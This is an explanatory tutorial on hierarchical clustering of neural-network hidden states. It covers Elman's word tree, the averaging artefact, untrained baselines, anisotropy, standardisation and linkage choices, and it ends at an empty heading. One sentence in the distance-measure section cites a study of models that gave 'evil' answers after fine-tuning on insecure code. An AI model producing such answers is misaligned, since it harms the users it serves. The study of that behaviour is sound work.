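# Hierarchical clustering of hidden states in sequence models: how to build the tree, check it against known labels, and avoid reading too much into it

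## What hidden states are and how to read a dendrogram

Hierarchical clustering of hidden states is a method for studying what a neural network has learned from sequences such as sentences, speech or DNA. The network turns each element it reads into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A researcher collects these lists, measures the distances between them, and repeatedly joins the nearest ones until they form a single tree. Words with similar grammar or meaning are often on the same branch, even though the training data do not label either.

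Researchers have applied hierarchical clustering to hidden states since the first years of recurrent networks. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, clustered the hidden states of a small network that had learned strings from an artificial grammar. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, did the same for a network that predicted the next word in simple English sentences. Researchers still use the method on large language models, and Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, use it as one of the baselines for a newer method.

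### Hidden states

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit has a number called its activation, and the activations in one layer form a vector. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden" because they exchange signals only with other parts of the network. A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer after the model reads a given position in a sequence.

A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time and keeps a running state. In the version that Elman described, the network copies its hidden activations into a set of context units after every step. At the next step the hidden units receive both the new input and that copy. In symbols, leaving out constant terms:

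hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, W and U are tables of connection strengths that training adjusts, and f maps each number into a fixed range (0 to 1 in Elman's network). The first step has no previous state, so Elman set the context units to 0.5. Because hₜ₋₁ depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the first step, each hidden state can carry traces of all earlier inputs. Elman's word network had 150 hidden units, so each of its states was a list of 150 numbers.

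Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, hold one vector for every position at every layer rather than a single running state. Each layer computes its vectors by mixing information across positions. A ten-word sentence in a model with 24 layers therefore yields 240 hidden states if each word counts as one unit, so specifying a word's hidden state requires naming the layer. Yu and colleagues used the last layer, where one of their models, Qwen2.5-3B, has 2,048 numbers per vector. In a decoder-only model such as Llama or Qwen, the vector at each position reflects only its own word and those before it, while in an encoder such as BERT it also reflects the words that follow.

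### Types and tokens

A type is a word as such, and a token is one occurrence of it in one place. The philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a parent's note that contains the word "remember" once and the word "homework" three times. The note has two words if we count types and four if we count tokens. Engineers also use "token" for the unit of text that a language model reads, which may be only a piece of a word. The two uses are compatible, since each unit the model reads is an occurrence at some position.

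A model computes a hidden state for each token, or occurrence of a word, from the word and its context. Elman noted that his network therefore contained no representation of a word in isolation. His sentences contained about 27,000 occurrences of 29 different words, and no two occurrences of the same word produced exactly the same vector.

The researcher must therefore choose whether each leaf of the tree represents a type or a token. A leaf per type requires combining many vectors into one, usually by averaging, which can mislead, as Elman's own experiment shows. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a typical method with a leaf per token. Its clustering baseline drops words that occur fewer than five times, samples up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and divides the resulting tree into 400 groups. The same word can appear on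 several branches of a token tree, for instance "bank" among words about rivers and "bank" among words about lenders, but it appears only once in a tree of averages. Printed figures of the two kinds look much the same, so it helps to check which kind a figure shows.

### Building a small tree

Agglomerative clustering starts with every item in its own group. It merges the two closest groups and repeats until one group remains, which takes n − 1 merges for n items. The dendrogram is a tree diagram that shows each merge at the distance between the two groups it joined.

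Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, call the procedure greedy. It makes the best available merge at each step and never undoes one, so a bad early merge stays in the tree. Much of the early work on hierarchical clustering came from biological taxonomy in the 1950s and 1960s, where researchers hoped the tree would approximate the course of evolution. That history may partly explain the appeal of dendrograms, which look like family trees even when nothing in the data is related by descent.

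In an invented example, a network's hidden state is a single number, and five tokens have these states: boy 0, girl 1, cat 3.5, eat 9, see 11. The distance between two tokens is the difference between their numbers. The distance between two groups is defined by a rule called the linkage. This example uses the average distance over all pairs with one token from each group.

- Boy and girl are closest and merge at distance 1.
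- Eat and see merge at distance 2.
- Cat lies 3.5 from boy and 2.5 from girl, so it joins their group at the average, 3.
- The three nouns and the two verbs merge at 8.5, the average of six distances.

The dendrogram, lying on its side, looks like this:

```
boy  ────┐
         ├───────┐
girl ────┘       │
                 ├─────────────────────┐
cat  ────────────┘                     │


├──
eat  ────────┐                         │
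             ├─────────────────────────┘
see  ────────┘
     0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   merge height
```

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers each, but the procedure is the same once the distances are known.

### Reading it

The height at which two items' branches first meet shows how far apart the clustering places them. Statisticians call this height the cophenetic distance. "Boy" and "girl" meet at 1, "boy" and "cat" at 3, and "boy" and "eat" at 8.5.

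These heights summarize the distances between items and lose some information. Cat and eat are 5.5 apart in the data, and boy and see are 11 apart, but both pairs meet at a height of 8.5. Five items have ten pairwise distances, and the tree has only four merge heights to represent them. For 29 words, there are 406 distances and 28 heights.

The order of the leaves carries almost no information about similarity. In the drawing above, cat is next to eat only because of how the tree was laid out. If we swap the two branches that meet at height 3, the order becomes cat, boy, girl, eat, see, which puts girl beside eat and leaves every merge height unchanged. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 merges, and the two branches at each merge can be drawn in either order, so our five-leaf tree has 16 equally correct drawings. In *dendsort*, a paper on software for ordering the leaves, Sakai, Winand and colleagues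 (2014) describe reading similarity from neighbouring leaves as a common mistake. They also show that leaf order can affect how many clusters a reader sees. Using a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species, they drew the same clustering in four leaf orders, each beside a heat map of the distances. By their own reading, three of the drawings suggested two clusters and the fourth, ordered by their method, suggested three.

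Cutting the tree at a given height produces flat groups, each made up of the items joined below that height. A cut at 5 gives two groups here, nouns and verbs. A cut at 2.5 gives three, because cat now stands alone. Lowering the cut can only split groups. The procedure doesn't choose the height, though two groups is a tempting choice here because nothing merges between 3 and 8.5. Murtagh and Contreras acknowledge that the number of useful groups in a dendrogram can depend on the application.

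### Why use a tree on hidden states

Building the tree requires no labels, which helps when nobody knows in advance what a model distinguishes. A dendrogram also shows coarse and fine groupings together. For example, Elman's tree separated verbs from nouns and, within the nouns, animate from inanimate things.

The usual alternative to clustering is a probe, a classifier trained on labelled hidden states to predict a category chosen beforehand, such as noun or verb. Clustering groups hidden states using only the distances between them, and researchers use labels only afterwards, to check or name the groups.

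Clusters can therefore point to categories that nobody thought to probe for. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) gives an example from models of program code, using flat clusters rather than a tree. The study compared its clusters with known syntactic labels and also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, name them freely. Manual filtering and frequency analysis reduced the 1,724 raw names to 43 semantic tags. This is a productive way to get hypotheses, but the clustering only groups tokens. Whoever labels the groups chooses the names and decides which names mean the same thing.

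Building a tree from many hidden states takes a lot of memory, because 200,000 states form about 20 billion pairs to compare. Yu and colleagues measured 229 gigabytes of memory for hierarchical clustering at that size, and larger runs failed. K-means, which sorts items into a fixed number of flat groups around central points, handled 500,000 states in under 18 gigabytes. Researchers therefore build most trees of hidden states from a sample of tokens or a set of averages, and how they draw the sample affects the result.

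### Four separate claims

If the five-word tree above came from a real network, its split between nouns and verbs would not by itself show that the states form groups, that the groups are nested, that training produced them, or that the model uses them. A reader may infer all four from the drawing, but each needs its own test.

A dendrogram alone doesn't show that the states form groups, because agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any input, including input without groups. For example, suppose four states lie at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, which is almost evenly spaced. Average linkage joins the first two at height 1, the last two at 1.2, and the two pairs at 2.2, which gives a tree with two clear branches. Evidence for real groups would be gaps between them that are larger than structureless data would give. Agreement with categories known independently of the clustering is further evidence.

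Every dendrogram is nested by construction, so its nesting cannot count as a finding about the hidden states. If the states for "boy", "boys", "cat" and "cats" lie at the corners of a rectangle, one side separates singular from plural and the other separates human from animal. Neither distinction contains the other, but the tree must still place one above the other, and the one along the longer side goes on top. A test for hierarchy has to measure how well a tree reproduces the original distances and whether an arrangement without a hierarchy would do as well.

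The clusters in a dendrogram may not come from training, because a network with random weights also turns similar inputs in similar contexts into similar states. Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate that averaged states could fall into word categories "even without learning", because words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words. An untrained baseline repeats the analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and any grouping that appears there cannot be credited to training.

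A pattern can be present in the hidden states without affecting the model's output. Testing whether it has an effect requires changing the states and measuring how the output changes. Yu and colleagues treated the average vector of a cluster as a direction, removed the part of a hidden state that lay along it, and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. With clusters from a hierarchical method, on a task of sorting news articles by topic, the change was 0.722 for RoBERTa and 0.026 for Llama-2-7B. This isn't a controlled comparison, because RoBERTa had extra training on the task and Llama was only given a prompt.

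## Elman's tree of words and the averaging artefact

The best-known tree of hidden states comes from Elman's experiment on word order. He wrote the grammar of the training sentences, so readers can compare the tree with the categories he used. His article includes the main objection to the method in a footnote.

### The experiment

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 18 nouns and 11 verbs. For each sentence it picked a template, such as human noun, verb of eating, food noun, and filled each slot with a random word of the right class. "Woman smash plate" and "cat move" are typical results. The article's counts are inconsistent, but its argument doesn't depend on them. The text mentions 13 classes and 15 templates where the tables list 12 and 16, and the total number of words appears as 27,354, 27,454 and 27,534 in different places.

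The sentences followed one another without breaks. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, a single 1 and thirty 0s, with the 1 in a different position for each word. Two positions stayed free for later experiments. These vectors are orthogonal (at right angles to each other) and equally far apart. They therefore don't show that "boy" is more like "girl" than like "eat", so any grouping has to come from the order of the words.

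The network learned to predict the next word during six passes through the stream. It could not always predict the right word, because "woman smash" can continue with "plate" or "glass". Elman compared its output with the frequencies of the possible next words, which he counted in all the sentences that began the same way. The root-mean-square error was 0.053. The cosine between the output and these frequencies averaged 0.916, where 1 means identical proportions.

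Elman then froze the connections, ran the stream through the network once more and saved the hidden state at every word. Each word occurred about 950 times on average. He averaged the states for each word into one vector of 150 numbers and clustered the 29 averages.

### What the tree showed

Both main branches, nouns and verbs, divided further. In outline, with Elman's group labels slightly reworded:

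```
nouns
    animate
        human        woman, girl, man, boy
        animals
            small    mouse, cat, dog
            large    monster, lion, dragon
    inanimate
        food         sandwich, cookie, bread
        breakable    plate, glass
        other        car, book, rock
verbs
    always with an object
    sometimes with an object
    never with an object
```

The article gives neither the distance measure nor the linkage, and the axis under the tree is labelled only "Distance". This matters for the check on individual tokens described below.

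Elman also tested an invented word, "zog". He gave it an input vector the network had never received, put it in place of "man" throughout 10,000 new sentences, and ran these through the frozen network once. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been, among the human nouns. He compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its position in a sentence.

Another tree showed individual tokens of "boy" and "girl". For both words, with some exceptions, tokens at the start of a sentence were on one branch and tokens at the end were on another. Elman attributed this to the preceding words, which are similar for tokens at the end of a sentence but come from an unrelated sentence, and so amount to noise, for tokens at the start.

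### Plate's warning

Tony Plate's warning was that averaging could produce word categories without any learning. A simplified version of the network's update rule shows why. Without the function f, the rule is:

hₜ = W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁

This is a reasonable approximation for an untrained network, because small random connections keep the units in the middle of their range, where f is nearly a straight line. Now take every occurrence of a word w and average both sides. The input is the same each time and only the preceding state varies, so:

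mean state of w = W x(w) + U m(w)

Here x(w) is the input vector for w, and m(w) is the mean of all the states that came just before w.

The first term depends only on the word. Since x(w) contains a single 1, W x(w) is one column of the table W. In an untrained network the columns are random and all roughly the same distance apart, so this term doesn't place any pair of words much closer together than any other pair.

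The second term reflects a word's category. Elman's program filled each slot at random from its class, so "boy" and "girl" follow the same words at about the same rates. Over hundreds of occurrences, m(boy) and m(girl) become almost equal. The distance between the averages for "boy" and "girl" therefore comes almost entirely from the first term. The distance between "boy" and "eat" comes from both terms and is usually larger, so a clustering program will tend to join "boy" to "girl" first.

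Applying the update rule repeatedly shows what m(w) consists of:

mean state of w = W x(w) + U W p(w) + U² W q(w) + …

The vector p(w) lists how often each word of the vocabulary comes directly before w, and q(w) lists how often each comes two places before. Everything after the first term is a table of word frequencies passed through fixed connections. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly reveal the statistics of the training text rather than something about the network.

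The templates make these frequencies very distinctive. In the article's tables, nouns for food come only after a verb of eating, nouns for breakable objects only after a verb of destroying, and nouns for large animals only at the start of a sentence. Elman explained the large-animal branch by the verbs that follow those nouns, but what comes before them would be enough to set them apart.

Both of his further demonstrations fit this account. "Zog" probably used one of the two free input positions. If so, training never changed its connections, because the learning rule adjusts a connection only when its input is active. W x(zog) was then still random, so only the second term could have put "zog" among the human nouns. The test shows that context can place a word without any learning about that word, though an untrained network might not do the same, since the preceding states and U came from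 a trained one.

The matching subtrees of "boy" and "girl" follow from the same algebra. Take two tokens of "boy" with preceding states hₐ and h_b. The two tokens differ by U(hₐ − h_b), because the word's own term cancels out. Two tokens of "girl" with the same preceding states differ by the same vector, whatever numbers U contains.

### What training could add

Training can still shape the tree through W. A network predicts the next word more easily if words with similar successors have similar columns in W, and a random W has no such pattern.

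One branch of Elman's tree may reflect learning. Going by his templates and examples, "sleep" and "smell" both follow only human nouns, so the preceding words should contribute nearly the same amount to each verb's average. But "smell" takes an object, while "sleep" ends its sentence. Elman reports a separate group for verbs that never take an object, which the preceding words alone would not separate from "smell". I would count this as only modest evidence of learning, because the group is small and random connections can separate a few words by chance.

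Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and varied the averaging. When they averaged states by the current word, as Elman had done, nouns and verbs separated poorly. Averaging states by the next word produced a much better tree, which divided nouns from verbs and kept the kinds of nouns well apart, though it separated the kinds of verbs less precisely.

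The average of all states just before a word is m(w) itself, so Chater and Conkey's better tree was a tree of the context term, without the word's own term. This result supports Plate's point about where the categories come from, but it can't show whether training was necessary, because their network was trained. The network also predicted less accurately than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against 0.05, which may be why their first tree was poor. They suggested that the gap in accuracy might come from using one input unit per word, but Elman's article describes the same arrangement.

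### An example without learning

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the artefact. Suppose a stream alternates between a noun, "boy" or "girl", and a verb, "eat" or "see", with each word chosen at random. The network has eight hidden units and fixed connections. The first four units represent the current word with a 1 in its position and 0s elsewhere, in the order boy, girl, eat, see. The last four hold half of what the first four held one step earlier.

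The states for "boy" are:

- after "eat": (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0)
- after "see": (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5)
- on average: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25)

The average for "girl" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25), and the average for "eat" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0). "Boy" is at a distance of 1.41 from "girl" and 1.50 from "eat". A tree of the four averages joins "boy" with "girl" and "eat" with "see", and then joins the two pairs. The tree separates the nouns from the verbs, although no learning has taken place.

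A dendrogram drawn to scale would show that the gap between 1.41 and 1.50 is small, but the groups would still look exactly right to someone who read only the labels.

### Clustering every token

As a remedy, the footnote suggests clustering individual tokens and checking that each is closer to other tokens of its own word than to tokens of other words. Elman did this for the whole stream, which has about 377 million pairs of tokens. The tree was too large to print, but he reports that the numerical results indicated the same tree as before, with each word's leaf replaced by a branch of that word's tokens. No token appeared in another word's branch.

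This result rules out one way the averages could mislead, and it justifies treating each word as a group. If the tokens of "boy" had been scattered among those of other words, their average would have described none of them well.

This check doesn't answer Plate's objection, because an untrained network can also pass it. In the eight-unit network, two tokens of "boy" in different contexts are 0.71 apart, and the nearest token of any other word is 1.41 away. Kolen (1994) found in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* that the states of random recurrent networks already cluster by their most recent input.

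Elman's stronger claim is that the upper part of the tree also stayed the same, with words still grouped into categories. Whether this adds anything depends on the linkage. The table gives the merge heights for the tokens of the eight-unit network under three rules:

| Linkage | Tokens of one word | "Boy" with "girl", "eat" with "see" | Nouns with verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single (distance of the closest pair) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
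| Average (mean distance of all pairs) | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Complete (distance of the farthest pair) | 0.71 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Single and average linkage separate nouns from verbs when they cluster the tokens of a network that has learned nothing. Complete linkage produces a tie, so its tree has no real level at which the two categories separate.

Ward's linkage reintroduces the averaging directly because it compares the means of groups. Once the tokens of each word have merged, it compares the same distances, 1.41 and 1.50, that separated the averages. Average linkage behaves similarly because the mean squared distance between the members of two groups equals the squared distance between the group means plus the spread within each group. If all words have a similar spread, the pairs with the closest means tend to merge first.

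Elman doesn't name his linkage, so we can't tell how independent the second tree was of the first. Even if we knew he used complete linkage, we couldn't be sure, because its failure in one small example doesn't mean it would fail on every untrained network. An untrained baseline would test this directly, but neither Elman nor Chater and Conkey reports one.

### Limits that Elman named

Elman called the hierarchy "soft". Some categories were far apart in the space of hidden states, but others shared properties and had less distinct boundaries, so a word could be a marginal member of its group. A dendrogram hides this because it places every word on exactly one branch at each level.

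He also noted that the network received only the order of the words, not their meanings. Jay McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio. "Human" and "breakable" are therefore Elman's names for groups of words that occur in similar positions. In a grammar where food nouns always follow verbs of eating, grouping words by position puts the same words together as grouping them by meaning.

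The tree also does not show the order in which the hidden states occur as the network reads. It groups states only by similarity, so two networks could pass through similar states in a different order and give the same tree. To show how the states change over time, Elman proposed following their path along their principal components, the few directions in which the states vary most.

Elman took this up in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), a study of sentences with relative clauses. He described the categories from the 1990 experiment as static and said their relevance to grammatical structure was unclear. His example was the word "window", which is a noun in both "the boy broke the window" and "the window broke" but is the subject only in the second, a difference that a tree of averaged states can't show.

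## Preparing the hidden states and building the tree

Elman didn't name his distance measure or linkage, so a reader can't rebuild his tree from the article. Both affect which groups appear, as do several earlier choices, starting with which vectors to cluster.

### Layer and position

A transformer carries information from layer to layer in a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes the sum as input and adds its output to it. Researchers usually cluster the residual stream after a chosen layer, but can also cluster the output of attention alone, the part of a layer that mixes information across positions.

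In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense) from the hidden states of 25 language models. In the middle layers, accuracy for the dictionary form was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 using the residual stream, but only 0.2 to 0.4 using attention outputs.

In English, the classifiers' accuracy for the dictionary form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell in later layers, while their accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 or above in all layers. A tree from an early layer is therefore more likely to group occurrences of one word, and a tree from a late layer may group past-tense verbs. This is only a tendency, because a classifier can rely on a few useful directions, while a distance adds up differences along all of them. The classifiers also did about as well when each word form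 had a random label in place of its dictionary form, so the early layers may keep word forms apart without placing "walk" near "walked".

Studies differ in which layers they use. Yu and colleagues used the last layer because earlier work had found it the most closely aligned with a model's task. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, clustered each layer separately.

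Recurrent models can also offer a choice of which vectors to cluster. Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture, keeps an internal state and computes a separate output vector from it for each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained classifiers on both to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The classifier trained on the final internal state put all 1,043 test sentences in the larger class. The answers of the classifier trained on the token outputs correlated weakly with the labels, at about 0.25.

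Many models also split long words into pieces, each with its own hidden state. Li and Subramani used the last piece's hidden state because earlier work suggests that it carries the meaning of the whole word. The usual alternative is to average the hidden states of all the pieces.

### Sampling tokens

About one word in twenty in ordinary English text is "the". A plain sample of 100,000 tokens would give it about 5,000 leaves, while most words in the vocabulary would have only a handful. Yu and colleagues applied the limits mentioned earlier, at least five occurrences per word and a sample of 20, but kept all the tokens from which the model produces its answer. They removed punctuation and very common words only from the finished lists of cluster members, so these tokens still influenced where the clusters formed.

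A tree of averages needs a similar rule. Suppose a word's occurrences scatter around a centre at a mean squared distance of s². The average of n independent occurrences then has a mean squared distance of s²/n from the centre, and this error adds to the word's squared distance from every other word. A word with five occurrences has four times the error of a word with 20. This error alone will tend to make rare words join the tree late.

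### Vectors crowded in one direction

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Clustering programs use 1 − cos as the distance.

In many transformers, the hidden states of even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity because they share a large common component. This is called anisotropy. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), removes the shared component and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

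*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the shared part in the average hidden state of each word type. In GPT-2, the length of the mean of these averages grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. Let r be a typical word's distance from the mean, divided by the mean's length. It was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 at the last layer. If the words deviate from the mean in unrelated directions, the cosine between two of them is about 1/(1 + r²), which gives 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 at the last.

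The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds another, the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors, which approaches 1 when one shared direction dominates. Both need to be calculated separately at each layer, because a cosine of 0.8 can mean close similarity at one layer and be typical of random pairs at another. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine in Llama models jumped at the second layer and then fell.

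Highly anisotropic vectors can still be useful. Wagh and Singh found an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba's internal states and blamed it for their classifier's failure. But in the same paper, one kind of RoBERTa sentence vector had an average cosine of 0.9985 and still ranked sentence pairs by similarity of meaning fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.53 with human scores. The average cosine also depends heavily on the sample. For averaged Mamba outputs, they report 0.453 on ten sentences and 0.9966 on 1,500 sentence pairs.

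Centring subtracts the sample mean from every vector, which removes the shared component. It changes only trees that use cosine. Euclidean (straight-line) distance stays the same because the mean cancels out: (u − m) − (v − m) = u − v.

*Compression Hacking* (2025) describes a stronger remedy from earlier work on word vectors, which is to centre the vectors and then remove the few directions in which they vary most. This is riskier before clustering. If the largest difference in the sample is between nouns and verbs, the first direction removed may be the one that separates them.

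### A few very large dimensions

Centring doesn't fix the problem that some dimensions vary far more than others. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that average cosine doesn't measure this unevenness properly, and uses a score that does.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity between hidden states in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity. At the last layer, that dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

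A large but constant dimension would do little harm, since it would raise all cosines together. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well the resulting cosines predicted the original ones. After they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. In the last layer of GPT-2, the remaining dimensions explained 82% after they removed one dimension and 23% after they removed three. A tree built from such a layer mostly reflects a few of the 768 dimensions.

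Their results for Euclidean distance were similar, because a single high-variance dimension can dominate the distance. Suppose 767 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 50. The squared distance between two random states is on average proportional to the sum of the variances, 767 + 2,500, so the high-variance dimension accounts for 77% of it.

The paper's remedy is to standardise each dimension:

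z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

After standardising, cosine similarities agreed better with people's ratings of how similar words are. The size of the effect depends on the model and the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the order of cosine similarities before and after standardising, and for LLaMA2 the rank correlation was 0.96 on one set of English sentences and 0.65 on another.

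Standardising gives a dimension that is mostly noise as much weight as any other. But *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that the outlying dimensions track how frequent a token is, so a tree built without standardising may partly sort words into common and rare. Building the tree both ways takes little extra work and shows which groups depend on standardising.

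Large language models also produce extremely large activations at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports single activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest had a magnitude of 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The large activations appeared in two dimensions, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They emerged at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of".

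The hidden state of such a token is more than 2,500 away from those of ordinary tokens in Euclidean distance, whereas two states that differ by 0.5 in each of the model's 4,096 dimensions are only 32 apart. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the hidden state of such a token hardly changes from one input to another. First tokens from thousands of unrelated texts can therefore form one tight group, which a Euclidean tree will often split off at the top. The group then looks like the model's most important category, although its tokens need not have anything in common beyond their position.

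The simplest solution is to leave these tokens out before calculating means and standard deviations. If one token in a sample of 1,000 has a value of 2,622 in one dimension, that dimension has a standard deviation of about 83, and dividing by it nearly erases the differences among the other 999 tokens in that dimension.

Adding a start marker to the text can also change which token has massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B normally has them at the first full stop. When a start marker was added, they moved to the marker and the full stop became an ordinary token.

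### Cosine or Euclidean distance

Even after this preparation, Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree, because Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors' lengths. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) correlated distances between activations with how "evil" a model's answers were. For Gemma 3 models trained on insecure code, the correlation was positive with Euclidean distance and negative with cosine distance. The activations pointed in almost the same direction but had very different lengths, so Euclidean distance mainly measured length.

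A researcher who thinks length is irrelevant can scale every vector to length 1. Then the two measures have a simple relation:

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

After hidden states are scaled to length 1, Euclidean and cosine distance rank all pairs in the same order. Single and complete linkage use only that order to decide what to merge, so they give trees of the same shape with either distance. Average linkage may give differently shaped trees because it averages the distances themselves. Ward's linkage requires Euclidean distance, and scaling to length 1 is a common way to combine it with cosine.

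### Linkage formulas

Each time the algorithm merges the two closest groups, it needs the distance from the new group to every other group, and the linkage supplies it. In the formulas for two groups A and B, |A| is the number of members of A, and a and b stand for members of A and B:

- Single: the smallest d(a, b)
- Complete: the largest d(a, b)
- Average: the sum of all d(a, b), divided by |A| × |B|
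- Ward: |A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × |mean of A − mean of B|²

Ward's quantity is how much a merge increases the total squared distance between the points and their group means. It grows with group size, which is another reason to limit the number of tokens from frequent words. If the means of two groups are 1 apart, merging the groups adds 10 to this total when each has 20 tokens and 2,500 when each has 5,000. Without a limit, very common words can keep their own branches near the top of the tree just because they are common.

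Programs don't need to return to the original vectors after each merge. Lance and Williams showed in 1967 that one formula covers many linkages. When groups i and j merge, the distance from the new group to any other group k is:

d(i∪j, k) = αᵢ d(i, k) + αⱼ d(j, k) + β d(i, j) + γ |d(i, k) − d(j, k)|

| Linkage | αᵢ | αⱼ | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Complete | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
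| Average | nᵢ/(nᵢ + nⱼ) | nⱼ/(nᵢ + nⱼ) | 0 | 0 |
| Ward (squared distances) | (nᵢ + nₖ)/N | (nⱼ + nₖ)/N | −nₖ/N | 0 |

Here nᵢ is the size of group i, and N = nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) counts about 20 algorithms that fit this scheme or extensions of it.

Ward's row works only with squared distances, which some programs compute and others leave to the user. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (Murtagh and Legendre, 2011) compared two R functions with a "ward" option. One required the user to square the distances first and the other did not, so the same input gave different results. Using unsquared distances in the first function could change even the shape of the tree. Newer versions of the first function have two options, "ward.D" and "ward.D2", and only "ward.D2" squares the distances. Programs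 also differ in whether they print merge heights as squares or as square roots.

### One set of numbers, two trees

Suppose five hidden states lie on a line at 0, 2, 4.1, 6.3 and 9.3. The gaps between neighbours are 2, 2.1, 2.2 and 3, so there are no obvious groups. All linkages begin by merging 0 and 2 at height 2. The Lance-Williams formula then gives the distance from this pair to 4.1, which lies 4.1 from one member and 2.1 from the other. The distance is 2.05 + 1.05 − 1 = 2.1 for single linkage, 2.05 + 1.05 + 1 = 4.1 for complete linkage, and 2.05 + 1.05 = 3.1 for average linkage.

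The next closest pair is 4.1 and 6.3, at a distance of 2.2. Single linkage therefore adds 4.1 to the existing pair, while the other rules start a new one. The remaining merges follow from this:

| Linkage | Merge heights | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 2, 2.1, 2.2, 3 | ((((0, 2), 4.1), 6.3), 9.3) |
| Complete | 2, 2.2, 5.2, 9.3 | ((0, 2), ((4.1, 6.3), 9.3)) |
| Average | 2, 2.2, 4.1, 5.57 | ((0, 2), ((4.1, 6.3), 9.3)) |
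| Ward | 2, 2.2, 4.73, 8.62 | ((0, 2), ((4.1, 6.3), 9.3)) |

Ward's heights here are the square root of twice the increase in squared distance, which equals the ordinary distance for two single points.

At the top of the tree, single linkage separates 9.3 from everything else, while the other three rules separate {0, 2} from the rest. A reader who saw only the complete-linkage tree would find two well-separated branches, because its last merge is at height 9.3 and the one before is at height 5.2. Agreement among three of the four rules is no evidence for those branches, because all three favour compact groups. Average linkage nearly gave a different answer, since it joined 9.3 to {4.1, 6.3} at height 4.1 and would have joined the two pairs at 4.2. If the last point were at 9.5 instead, average linkage would split it off alone, as single linkage does.

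Single linkage adds points to a cluster one at a time whenever each has a near neighbour there, which is called chaining. In a large sample of tokens, a few stray states between two real groups can join them. With complete linkage, one unusual member can instead keep two otherwise close groups apart.

Some other rules can produce an inversion, which is a merge at a lower height than the one before it. Centroid linkage, which uses the distance between group means, produces one when three points form an equilateral triangle with sides of 2. The first merge is at height 2, and the second is at 1.73, the distance from the remaining point to the mean of the other two. Murtagh and Contreras note that single, complete, average and Ward linkage never produce inversions. Cutting a tree at a fixed height makes sense only if the tree has no inversions.

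### Cutting rules

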